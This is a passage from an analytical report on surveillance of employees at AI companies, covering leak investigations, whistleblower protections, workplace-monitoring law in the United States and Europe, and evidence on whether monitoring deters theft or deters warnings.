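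Searching messages for the source of a leak can also cast suspicion on dissenters. Former employees cited by Palazzolo said everyone at OpenAI constantly uses Slack to discuss work. If an article revealed that Ellen's company had skipped a safety test, the closest match on Slack might be the message in which Ellen objected to it. She would be the obvious suspect, even if one of the 400 people who could read her message had called the reporter. An investigator could reduce this risk by first checking access logs for the leaked documents, and reading messages only if the logs left a few plausible suspects.

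### Dismissals over leaks

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. It was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked.

In a later podcast interview, Aschenbrenner said he had raised concerns about OpenAI's security with its board and then received a formal warning from human resources, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He also said the company questioned him about his team's loyalty and gave his security concerns as a reason for dismissing him. NDTV reported that he told the podcast the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback. He denies that it contained sensitive information. An OpenAI spokesperson said the dismissal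 had nothing to do with his security memo, according to Digital Trends.

Both sides could be partly right. A company may have a rule against sending documents outside and still enforce it more strictly against someone who has annoyed its executives. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other researchers who asked outsiders to comment on similar drafts. If they kept their jobs, Aschenbrenner's explanation would be more convincing.

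On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three more researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and the case involved work with an outside AI evaluation group, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an AI safety organisation. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the weeks before, and Wang had signed the July letter. The posts may have had nothing to do with the dismissals, and the accusation alone does not show that the researchers meant any harm.

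Neither Aschenbrenner's document nor the information allegedly shared in October went to a newspaper or a rival. Researchers often need outside experts to check their work, especially on safety, so a company that wants fewer such disputes could give staff a quick way to get permission to share it. It should also tell them which organisations have already signed confidentiality agreements.

It can be very hard to prove why a company dismissed a critic. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and a colleague with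 a similar concern might decide not to risk raising it.

### What policies and laws protect

Engineers have several partial protections, which differ in who may report, what they may report and to whom.

| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Staff and contractors who raise good-faith safety concerns inside the company or with public authorities | Leaks to the press; a right to share secrets with outside researchers |
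| California's SB 53 | Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to authorities or certain managers | Most other staff; smaller dangers; leaks to the press |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, former employees, contractors, applicants and others who report breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Dangers that break no EU law; most disclosures to the public |
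| US National Labor Relations Act | Employees who act together over pay or working conditions, with or without a union | Supervisors and contractors; complaints unconnected with working conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public or national security, even if no law is broken | Leaks to the press; Congress had not passed it as of August 2026 |

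The AI safety category in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) covered only violations of law, regulation or company policy. The version that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January broadened this to any good-faith concern that a model or product could cause harm. Staff can report anonymously through a hotline, and they can go to public authorities without telling the company first. In 2024, by contrast, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

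The same policy lists media leaks as misconduct. It also counts taking documents out of the company's systems as theft "unless protected by law", so an engineer may need legal advice before saving evidence. A 2016 federal law protects people who give a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't cover an engineer who wants to report a danger that is legal.

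A company's internal policies do not usually create rights that a court will enforce, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports whistleblowers at AI companies. OpenAI's policy also names the security team among those that may investigate reports of misconduct, so an engineer who suspects that team of reading too many messages might reasonably prefer to report it elsewhere.

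Other companies reveal less. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said its policy was not public, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI preferred not to answer. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. This worry is legitimate, but a law that protects only confidential reports to authorities creates much less risk than one that protects leaks to the press.

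SB 53 sets a high threshold for reports of danger, which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If Ellen thought the untested model might give a few users harmful medical advice, her concern would probably not meet that threshold. Her job might also exclude her, because the act protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the most serious risks. California's general whistleblower law could still protect her if the company had broken another law.

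The EU directive covers more people and sometimes allows them to go public. OpenAI's policy lists the main exceptions for its European staff. An employee who goes public may be protected if an earlier report did not lead to proper action in time, if the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. An engineer in Dublin who contacts a newspaper could therefore have a defence that a colleague in San Francisco would lack.

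US labour law fits the July letter poorly because the letter was about danger to the public rather than working conditions, and executives such as Amodei would not be protected in any case. The law fits a June 2024 open letter somewhat better. In that letter, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and they asked for protection from retaliation. Both issues are closer to working conditions.

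The federal bill would fill the largest gap, since many of the dangers that worry AI engineers are not illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have applied the "substantial and specific" standard to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. This makes the bill less likely to protect every vague worry about AI.

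### Does monitoring deter warnings?

Critics of monitoring argue that employees often see dangers before outsiders do, and the early complaints about OpenAI's security support this. The June 2024 open letter described employees as "among the few people who can hold [AI companies] accountable to the public", according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

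Some employees will speak up only if they think the company cannot identify or punish them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Many people would have signed. OpenAI then backed down and dropped such terms. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, welcomed the change but said that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

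Monitoring makes it seem more likely that the company will find out who spoke. An engineer who knows that security staff can search Slack may hesitate even to ask a colleague how to report a problem. Because it is hard to tell a leak from a protected disclosure, fear of a leak investigation may also stop lawful reports. If this reasoning is right, the public loses some of the warnings that whistleblower laws are supposed to encourage.

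Security staff can fairly reply that leak tracing starts from a known disclosure, so investigators look for a source among the people who had the information instead of scoring everyone's loyalty. The company can exclude the hotline, messages to lawyers and contact with regulators from the search. Leaks can also make people less safe, since an article about a weakness in a company's defences may help an attacker.

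This works well when someone has leaked a product launch, but less well when the article is about a danger. Ellen might have given the test results only to the attorney general, while somebody else talked to the reporter. The search could still lead to her copy of the file and expose her report. Excluding the hotline also would not protect an ordinary Slack message in which she asked a friend whether to use it. Staff cannot check what the company excludes, but they would have more reason to trust it if someone outside the security team had to approve and record each search.

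There is little evidence that monitoring deters warnings. Researchers do not seem to have measured its effect at AI companies, so the evidence is mostly what insiders say they fear. AIWI cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that internal reporting may increase the risk. But that depends on how many whistleblowers report internally. If 95 percent do, a 90 percent share of the cases would mean that they suffer retaliation less often than the rest. The figure also does not measure the effect of monitoring.

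Open criticism has continued. Five months after the report about OpenAI's leak-tracing tool, 867 people signed the July letter. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that researchers at both companies have publicly criticised their employers' decisions and pushed executives towards stronger safety measures. This suggests that monitoring does not silence everyone. But some of these researchers are extremely hard to replace, with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a junior engineer on a work visa has much more to lose. A useful report to a regulator also often requires confidential documents, which signing a letter does not.

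An AI company could use records it already has to test whether a leak-tracing tool deters staff from reporting concerns. It could compare the number of hotline reports per 1,000 employees, and the share made anonymously, in the year before and the year after staff learned of the tool. A sharp fall in reports would be a reason for concern, unless other evidence showed that the company had become safer.

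## What the law lets an employer watch

In the United States, a private employer may generally monitor its own computers once it has told staff, though statutes put some things off limits, such as private email accounts and most lie detector tests. The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches applies only to the government, so it does not protect an engineer from a private company. In the European Union and the UK, the employer must tell staff and also show that it needs the information and that the need justifies the intrusion. Monitoring software that an AI company uses freely in San Francisco could therefore be unlawful in its Munich office.

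### Why a signature is not enough in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets an employer use personal data only on one of six legal bases. Consent is one of them, but it counts only if the person is free to refuse, and an engineer who fears for her job is not. Staff can also withdraw consent at any time, which a thief could do to avoid being monitored. European regulators therefore advise against relying on consent for most uses of data at work.

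Employers usually justify monitoring by their legitimate interests, which they may pursue unless employees' interests outweigh them. The monitoring must therefore be proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim, is needed for that aim, and does no more harm than the aim justifies. Suppose a company wants to know when Ellen copies model weights. Protecting the weights is clearly a legitimate aim, and logging transfers from the server that holds them would pass the test. Recording her screen all day would probably fail because the server log already shows the copy. Listening to her calls with her sick father might conceivably reveal something the log doesn't record, but it would harm her far more than the aim justifies.

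The GDPR's purpose limitation rule also bars an employer from collecting data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. For example, a company that logs downloads to detect theft cannot quietly use the same logs to find out who works the shortest hours.

Before starting any monitoring that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the company must write a data protection impact assessment. This describes the monitoring, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks to staff and the safeguards against them. If the risk remains high despite the safeguards, the company must consult the regulator before the monitoring starts. The company should also record in the assessment how many innocent people it expects to flag (150, for example) and what will happen to them.

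The UK kept most of these rules when it left the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. The ICO tells employers to use the least intrusive method that would work, and recommends an impact assessment even where the law does not require one.

### Work accounts and devices

Two American federal laws govern the reading of messages. The Wiretap Act makes it a crime to use a device to intercept the contents of a conversation, call or electronic message. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of this kind of offence over the recorder at OpenAI. The Stored Communications Act covers messages already stored on a server and forbids unauthorised access to them.

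The Wiretap Act and the Stored Communications Act both have exceptions wide enough for most workplace monitoring. The Wiretap Act allows an interception if one party consents, unless the purpose is criminal or otherwise wrongful, and employers obtain that consent by having staff accept a monitoring policy. It also lets a business listen to calls on its own telephone equipment in the ordinary course of business. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a federal appeals court held that this second exception covers a personal call only for as long as the listener needs to find out that it is personal. The Stored Communications Act exempts whoever provides the message service, so a company that runs its own email system can usually search the mailboxes on it.

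Some states are stricter. California requires every party to a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, so Ellen's consent does not cover the person she is talking to. Maine recently joined New York, Connecticut and Delaware in requiring employers to announce electronic monitoring, according to Fisher Phillips' *Maine Sets New Restrictions on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance*.

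| State | When the employer must tell staff | Who enforces the rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | In writing at hiring, with the employee's acknowledgement, and on a posted notice | Attorney general | Up to $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 after that |
| Maine | Before monitoring starts, during job interviews and in writing every year | Department of Labor | $100 to $500 per violation |
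| California | At or before the point where the employer collects the data | Privacy agency and attorney general | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |

New York's fines are too small to worry an AI company. The notice the state requires is also too general to tell engineers what the company looks for. Under the statute (Public.Law, *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 52-C\*2*), an employer must warn staff that it may monitor any and all of their calls, emails and internet use at any time.

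The New York law exempts software that manages the type or volume of email or internet traffic, if it does not target a particular individual and runs solely to maintain or protect the computer system. A spam filter would qualify, but behaviour analytics probably would not, because it builds a separate baseline for each person.

The California Consumer Privacy Act protects employees because it defines a consumer as any resident of California. Since 2020, the employers it covers have had to tell employees what data they collect and why. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) wrongly states that the act does not require employers to notify employees. An exemption from most of the act's other duties expired in January 2023. Employers must now also say how long they keep each kind of data, and collect and keep only what is reasonably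 necessary and proportionate to their purpose.

Now that the exemption has expired, Ellen can also ask for a copy of the personal information the company holds about her. The act's definition of personal information includes inferences about someone's "psychological trends" and "predispositions", so it appears to cover an insider risk profile. The company may withhold trade secrets and use several other exceptions, so she might not get everything.

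The leading European case on work messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. It rules on what states do rather than what companies do, but national courts have to follow its approach when they judge employers.

Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in charge of sales, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company, which banned personal use of its computers, monitored the account for about a week in July 2007 and confronted him with 45 pages of messages, including some to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. It dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. The European court ruled by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly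 because they had not established whether the company had warned him that it might read the content of his messages. It set out six factors for national courts to consider.

| Factor | What it would mean for Ellen's messages |
|---|---|
| Advance notice | Did the company clearly tell her, before it began, that it might monitor her messages and how? |
| Extent of the monitoring | Did it record only whom she wrote to, or also read what she wrote? For how long, and how many people saw the results? |
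| Reasons | Did it have a legitimate reason, and a weightier one if it read the contents? |
| Less intrusive methods | Could it have checked file transfers instead? |
| Consequences | Did it use the results for the purpose it had announced, and what happened to her? |
| Safeguards | Could it open her messages without having warned her beforehand? |

Bărbulescu knew that his employer had banned personal messages, but the court held that an employer's rules cannot reduce private social life at work to nothing. Banning personal conversation on Slack would therefore do little to entitle an AI company to treat every message its engineers send there as company business.

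### Private accounts and personal devices

American law is much stricter about accounts that the employer does not provide. Gelman and colleagues cite *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp*, in which a federal court in New York found that a company had broken the Stored Communications Act by accessing an employee's personal email accounts. The company could not use the emails in its lawsuit. Finding a password saved on a work laptop therefore does not give an employer permission to open the employee's personal account.

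Illinois's Right to Privacy in the Workplace Act forbids employers to demand the password to an employee's personal online account or make the employee open the account in front of them. But an employer with specific information that an employee has moved confidential data to a personal account may ask to see the content in question. California's Labor Code has a similar ban and a similar exception for investigations of misconduct. New York also limits requests for access to personal accounts.

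These exceptions matter because personal accounts are a common destination for stolen files. Google had a specific reason to suspect Linwei Ding of misconduct, so California's rule would have allowed it to ask him to show relevant content from his account instead of taking his word that he had deleted the files. A company with no such reason is not allowed to ask every engineer to open their cloud storage once a year. It can still log or block uploads from its own network, which reveals less about the engineer and works before the files have gone.

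Personal phones raise the same problem, because many engineers read work messages on them. Under Maine's new law, an employer needs an employee's permission to install software that collects data on a personal device, according to the Maine Department of Labor's *Maine Employer Surveillance* (2026). The employer also may not punish anyone for using their rights under the law. An AI company that wants full control over the devices that connect to its systems should give its engineers work phones. This would cost perhaps a few hundred dollars per engineer and avoid most disputes over monitoring personal phones.

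### Location and cameras

Maine's law also bans audio and video monitoring in an employee's home or personal vehicle, or on the employee's other property, unless the job requires it. The law passed without the governor's signature, according to the Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026), and took effect on 29 July 2026. It does not apply to security cameras or to GPS tracking of company vehicles, according to Storey's *Maine Enacts Law to Protect Workers from Employer Surveillance*. An employer in Portland could therefore still film its server room, but could not turn on an engineer's laptop camera at home to check who was using the machine.

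Cameras in offices are generally lawful in the United States if they are visible and record no sound, though states such as New York and California ban them in toilets and changing rooms. Hidden cameras are legally riskier. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), the director of a home for abused children in California learned that someone was viewing pornography at night on an office computer. He hid a camera in the office, which two women used by day, and switched it on only after they had gone home. The state's supreme court held that he had intruded on their privacy, but not seriously enough to make the employer liable, because he had a good reason and had limited the filming.

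The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019). A supermarket near Barcelona was losing about €8,000 to €25,000 of stock a month. Its manager told staff about new cameras at the doors but not about others pointed at the tills. Ten days of film showed several employees stealing, and the company dismissed 14 people. The court applied the factors from *Bărbulescu* and found no violation by 14 votes to 3, despite the lack of notice. It reasoned that the losses were large, the suspicion was reasonable, few people saw the film, and the tills were in a public area. But the court warned that a slight suspicion of theft would not be enough to justify secret filming.

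The ICO similarly expects employers to reserve covert monitoring for exceptional cases, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct, with approval from senior management. If an AI company in London or San Francisco found a recorder in a meeting room, it could probably hide a camera there for a week to see who came back for the recorder. Permanent hidden cameras over the desks of engineers with relatives abroad would fail all of these tests, and would probably break discrimination law too.

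Many secure rooms open with a fingerprint or a face scan. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act allows this if the employer first explains in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and obtains a signed release. Employees can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In a 2023 case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each scan created a new claim. The company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Legislators amended the act the next year to limit each person to one recovery.

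A signed release would have been little help to Serco Leisure, a British company that used face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. In February 2024 the ICO ordered it to stop because it had not shown why ID cards or fobs were inadequate and had not offered staff a clear alternative. An AI company would have a stronger case than Serco for scanning the few people who enter the room where it keeps model weights, since a colleague can borrow a fob, but not for scanning all staff to record attendance.

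### Health, personality and lie detectors

Programmes based on the critical pathway collect information about illness, drinking and personality, which the law protects more than login times. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may not ask applicants about disabilities or give them medical examinations before offering a job. After an offer, it may do both if it does so for everyone entering the same kind of job. Once someone is employed, these questions and examinations must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. This generally requires objective evidence that a condition stops the person from doing the job or makes them dangerous.

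Some personality tests count as medical examinations. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire the company had used to choose managers, was a medical examination because it can help to reveal mental illness, regardless of why the company used it. A questionnaire about honesty or work habits usually does not count as one. An AI company that wanted to copy the Energy Department's yearly interviews with a psychologist would have to show that they were necessary for each kind of job. It might be able to show this for the employees responsible for its model weights, but probably not for all its engineers.

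Notes on employees' families can also create legal problems. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars most employers from asking about the medical history of relatives. If Ellen mentions over coffee that her father is ill, her manager has done nothing wrong, but he may break the law if he then asks for the diagnosis to record it as a stressor.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or even suggesting a lie detector test. Government agencies are exempt and may test some contractors' staff. A private employer investigating a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, may ask an employee to take a polygraph if the employee had access to the missing property and the employer can explain in writing why it reasonably suspects them. It may not dismiss someone for failing or refusing unless it has other evidence. Routine polygraphs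 for AI engineers, which some security specialists favour, would therefore be illegal at a private company unless Congress changed the law.

The GDPR puts data about health, religion, political opinions and trade union membership in a special category that employers may use only under narrow exceptions. H&M, the clothing retailer, ignored these limits at a service centre in Nuremberg. According to HmbBfDI's *29. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2021), the annual report of Hamburg's data protection authority, team leaders held a "Welcome Back Talk" with staff who had been on holiday or off sick, and wrote down their symptoms and diagnoses. Some also recorded what they had heard in corridors about family problems and religious beliefs. Up to 50 other managers could read some of the notes, and the company used them in decisions about people's jobs.

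The practice had gone on since at least 2014. It became known in October 2019, when a configuration error opened the notes to the whole company for several hours. The authority examined about 60 gigabytes of data and fined H&M €35.3 million. The decision is final. H&M apologised and paid compensation to the employees.

H&M's notes would have been useful to an analyst looking for insider threats, although H&M kept them for other reasons. The critical pathway model treats illness and family trouble as stressors, so a manager who recorded them after every absence would be following it conscientiously. A security purpose would give an AI company a better reason than H&M had for keeping such notes, but it would not justify collecting diagnoses from hundreds of people whom nobody suspected, or letting 50 managers read them.

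### Automated scores

CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains why the CNIL, the French data protection authority, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023. Workers in the company's French warehouses use scanners that record each item they handle. The CNIL objected to three measures based on these records. One flagged a worker who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one, and the other two recorded interruptions of one to ten minutes and of more than ten minutes. The CNIL also thought it excessive to keep all the data and statistics on every worker for 31 days.

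Amazon appealed and won on the first point. On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that the measures were lawful because they did not exceed what the company's legitimate interests required or intrude too far on workers' privacy, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026). PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports two details that mattered: the speed alert looked for storage errors rather than slow workers, and Amazon measured short interruptions only just before and after scheduled breaks. But the court agreed that Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days, and set the fine at €15 million.

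The ruling helps employers that measure something narrow for a reason they can state. It poses a problem for behaviour analytics, which may need up to six months of activity to build a baseline, nearly six times as long as Amazon kept its data. Security teams have a fair reason to keep transfer logs for longer, with access tightly restricted, because thefts can be slow. Google found Ding's uploads from 2022 only because it still had records of them more than a year later. The same reason does little to justify keeping a daily score for each engineer. An employer could delete the scores after a few weeks and recalculate them if it had a reason to investigate someone.

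In a smaller French case in December 2024, the CNIL fined a property company €40,000 for filming its staff continuously and using software that logged periods without keyboard or mouse activity and took regular screenshots. Such software could have logged an engineer as idle for pausing ten minutes to think.

The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions come with safeguards such as human review. Having an analyst approve each suspension may not be enough to avoid this rule. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, about a German credit-scoring firm, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could well apply if analysts suspend nearly everyone whose score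 exceeds 3. The UK loosened its version of the rule in 2025 but still requires safeguards, including a way to contest the decision.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing, so under the European Commission's guidelines it does not apply to software that judges mood from the words of a message. The Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, but the guidelines limit safety to life and health, which excludes protecting property from theft. An AI company therefore may not scan engineers' faces in video calls for signs of resentment, even to prevent the theft of its model weights.

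The act also treats as high-risk any AI system intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of workers. Employers will have to assign trained people to oversee such a system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. They would probably cover a tool that gives each engineer a risk score, but probably not one that only searches outgoing files for passwords.

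California regulations in force since January 2026 require a company to write a risk assessment if it uses software to infer an employee's reliability, behaviour or similar traits from systematic observation. If the monitoring began before the regulations took effect, the company has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. From January 2027, it must also give notice before it lets software replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in decisions such as suspension or dismissal.

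### Reading engineers' messages in San Francisco and Munich

Suppose Ellen's company wants a language model to scan every email and Slack message that its engineers write. The model would look for messages that send secrets outside the company or sound disgruntled, and an analyst would read the ones it flagged.

In San Francisco, the company could probably do this. Under federal law, its monitoring policy would count as the engineers' consent, and its privacy notice would have to list message contents among the data collected. The main legal risk comes from outsiders who write to the engineers, because they haven't consented and California's wiretap law requires everyone's consent to the reading of a message in transit. The company could reduce this risk by scanning stored copies after delivery. It would also need a risk assessment and should keep the model away from protected disclosures.

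California's constitution gives people a right to privacy that applies to private employers too, but a clear monitoring policy weakens an employee's claim. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), an employee had emailed her lawyer from a work computer after her employer warned staff that such messages were not private. A state appeals court compared this to consulting the lawyer in the employer's conference room, in a loud voice, with the door open, and held that the emails could be used at trial. An engineer who wants legal advice about a dangerous model should use her own phone and account.

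In Munich, the company would first have to negotiate with its works council, if its staff had elected one. German law gives the council a say over any technical system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides, and the company may not switch the system on in the meantime. The company would also need a legal basis and an impact assessment under the GDPR. The search for disgruntled messages would be very hard to defend in that assessment, because disgruntlement predicts theft poorly and the search means analysing everything that hundreds of innocent people write, including messages about their health or their union.

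German law also requires suspicion before an employer investigates an individual. An employer may use an employee's data to uncover a crime only if it has documented facts that point to that person and the use is proportionate. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court applied similar reasoning to the case of a web developer whose employer had installed a keylogger, a program that records every keystroke. The program showed that he had done private work in office hours. The court excluded the evidence because the employer had no concrete suspicion when it started recording, and the developer won his case against dismissal.

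At a Paris office, the company would have to inform each employee and consult the works council before it began monitoring. French courts presume that messages on a work account are professional, but since a 2001 ruling against Nikon they have protected messages an employee marks as personal, even if the employer forbids private use. A thief could exploit this by typing "personal" in the subject line, but a court can still order a search if the company has grounds for one.

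A narrower tool would have a good chance of being legal in all three cities. It would check only messages and attachments that leave the company, and look for passwords, source code or parts of the model weights. It would ignore tone, discard everything that did not match, and show the analyst only the matching passage. To read more, the analyst would have to write down a reason to suspect that engineer and get approval from someone outside the security team. The company would lose its list of unhappy engineers, which was the least reliable part of the plan.

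## When monitoring is worth its cost to staff

Even where the law allows close monitoring, an AI company still has to decide whether it does enough good to justify its effect on staff. The case for it runs as follows:

1. The theft or sabotage of an advanced AI model could do enormous harm.
2. Some insiders would do it if they had the chance.
3. Close monitoring makes them less likely to succeed.
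4. No milder measure works as well.
5. The company should therefore monitor its staff closely.

The claims about harm and about willing insiders are easier to defend than the claims about what monitoring achieves.

### Large harms and small improvements

The first claim is plausible, because a company cannot take back stolen model weights. But if the possible harm is large enough, almost any monitoring seems justified, even a camera in every engineer's bedroom, as long as it makes that harm very slightly less likely.

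A defender of monitoring can fairly reply that the company could protect the weights without the camera. But that means the company cannot decide whether to monitor based on the size of the harm alone. It also has to ask how much risk monitoring would remove after it has taken milder measures.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an insider will steal the weights this year, and the theft would cost $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, so reading every employee's messages is worth $10 million a year if it would prevent one theft in ten. If the company first restricts access to the weights and cuts the chance of theft to 0.1 percent, reading messages is worth only $1 million a year. If the monitoring also drives away ten engineers, replacing them at $200,000 each costs more than the monitoring saves. These figures are invented, but they show why intrusive monitoring looks most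 valuable at a company that does little to restrict access.

Some insiders are clearly willing to steal, since a jury convicted Linwei Ding of taking Google's trade secrets. It is much less clear how many would take model weights. Nobody has proved that an insider did so in any of the five known cases at AI companies. Gelman and colleagues cite a figure from DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, that 15 percent of departing employees stole sensitive intellectual property, but that share depends heavily on what counts as sensitive. The argument holds even if only a few insiders are willing to steal, and an AI company would be unwise to assume it has none.

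### How people react to monitoring

Monitoring can prevent theft by catching thieves or by deterring people from trying. Software catches some thieves but also raises many false alarms. Deterrence depends on how people behave when they know someone is watching.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples, probably including many of the same ones. The table gives both papers' results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

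| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (21 samples) | 0.11 (34 samples) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (11 samples) | −0.10 (16 samples) |
| Work performance | 0.05 (37 samples) | −0.01 (32 samples) |
| Feeling that the employer invades one's privacy | 0.34 (4 samples) | Not included |
| Rule-breaking and other counterproductive behaviour | Not reported separately | 0.09 (11 samples) |

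Neither team found a clear effect on overall performance, but both found that monitored people were slightly more stressed. In a random pair of one monitored and one unmonitored employee, the monitored one would be the more stressed roughly 56 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

Averages like these may leave out other harms. *Watched but Not Seen* (Jansen, Noorda and colleagues, 2026) treats electronic monitoring as "workplace imprisonment" and considers its effect on social recognition. An engineer might reasonably resent software that records everything she does at a company where nobody notices her work.

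An AI company that monitors engineers to prevent theft may not care that monitoring fails to make them more productive, but the link between monitoring and rule-breaking should worry it more. However, the studies behind that link covered conduct far less serious than espionage, such as browsing the web at work. They also relied on reports from employees and their coworkers. All but one took place outside the laboratory, so some employers may have introduced monitoring because staff were already breaking rules. Half of all the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled date from 2009 or earlier.

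Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) first surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. The researchers then gave another 200 employees tasks on which they could cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. The article gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much this matters. Siegel and colleagues' pool also includes research by Thiel's team, so the two findings are not fully independent.

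Thiel and colleagues think monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their own conduct. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behavior. They cheated less when the researchers treated them respectfully and paid them the promised reward.

Monitoring may also undermine appeals to conscience. *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021) reports an experiment in which telling gig workers about an organisation's values reduced misconduct. Also telling them about monitoring largely cancelled the improvement, perhaps because they felt less trusted. The effect could be stronger among AI engineers who chose a company for its mission, or weaker because they have careers to protect.

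Cheating on a task in an experiment is very different from stealing model weights, which can lead to prison. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter a specific act, such as theft by restaurant workers. A log of who copies the weights also covers one specific, serious act, and engineers know the consequences of committing it. Reading all their messages covers everything they say, most of which is none of the company's business. There is reason to expect the log to deter some thieves, but much less reason to expect wider monitoring to deter many more.

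### Locks that apply to everyone

The weakest part of the case for close monitoring is the claim that no milder measure works as well. Access controls can prevent much of the same harm without requiring anyone to judge an engineer's character.

Suppose 300 engineers can copy a model's weights but only 20 need to. Under least privilege, the company could limit the other 280 to a server that runs the model without releasing its weights. This would cut the number of people who can directly copy the file by 93 percent, and the company would no longer need to monitor the 280 for such copying. Access can also be temporary. The Frontier Model Forum advises against permanent credentials, so an engineer who needs the weights on Tuesday could receive a key that expires that night.

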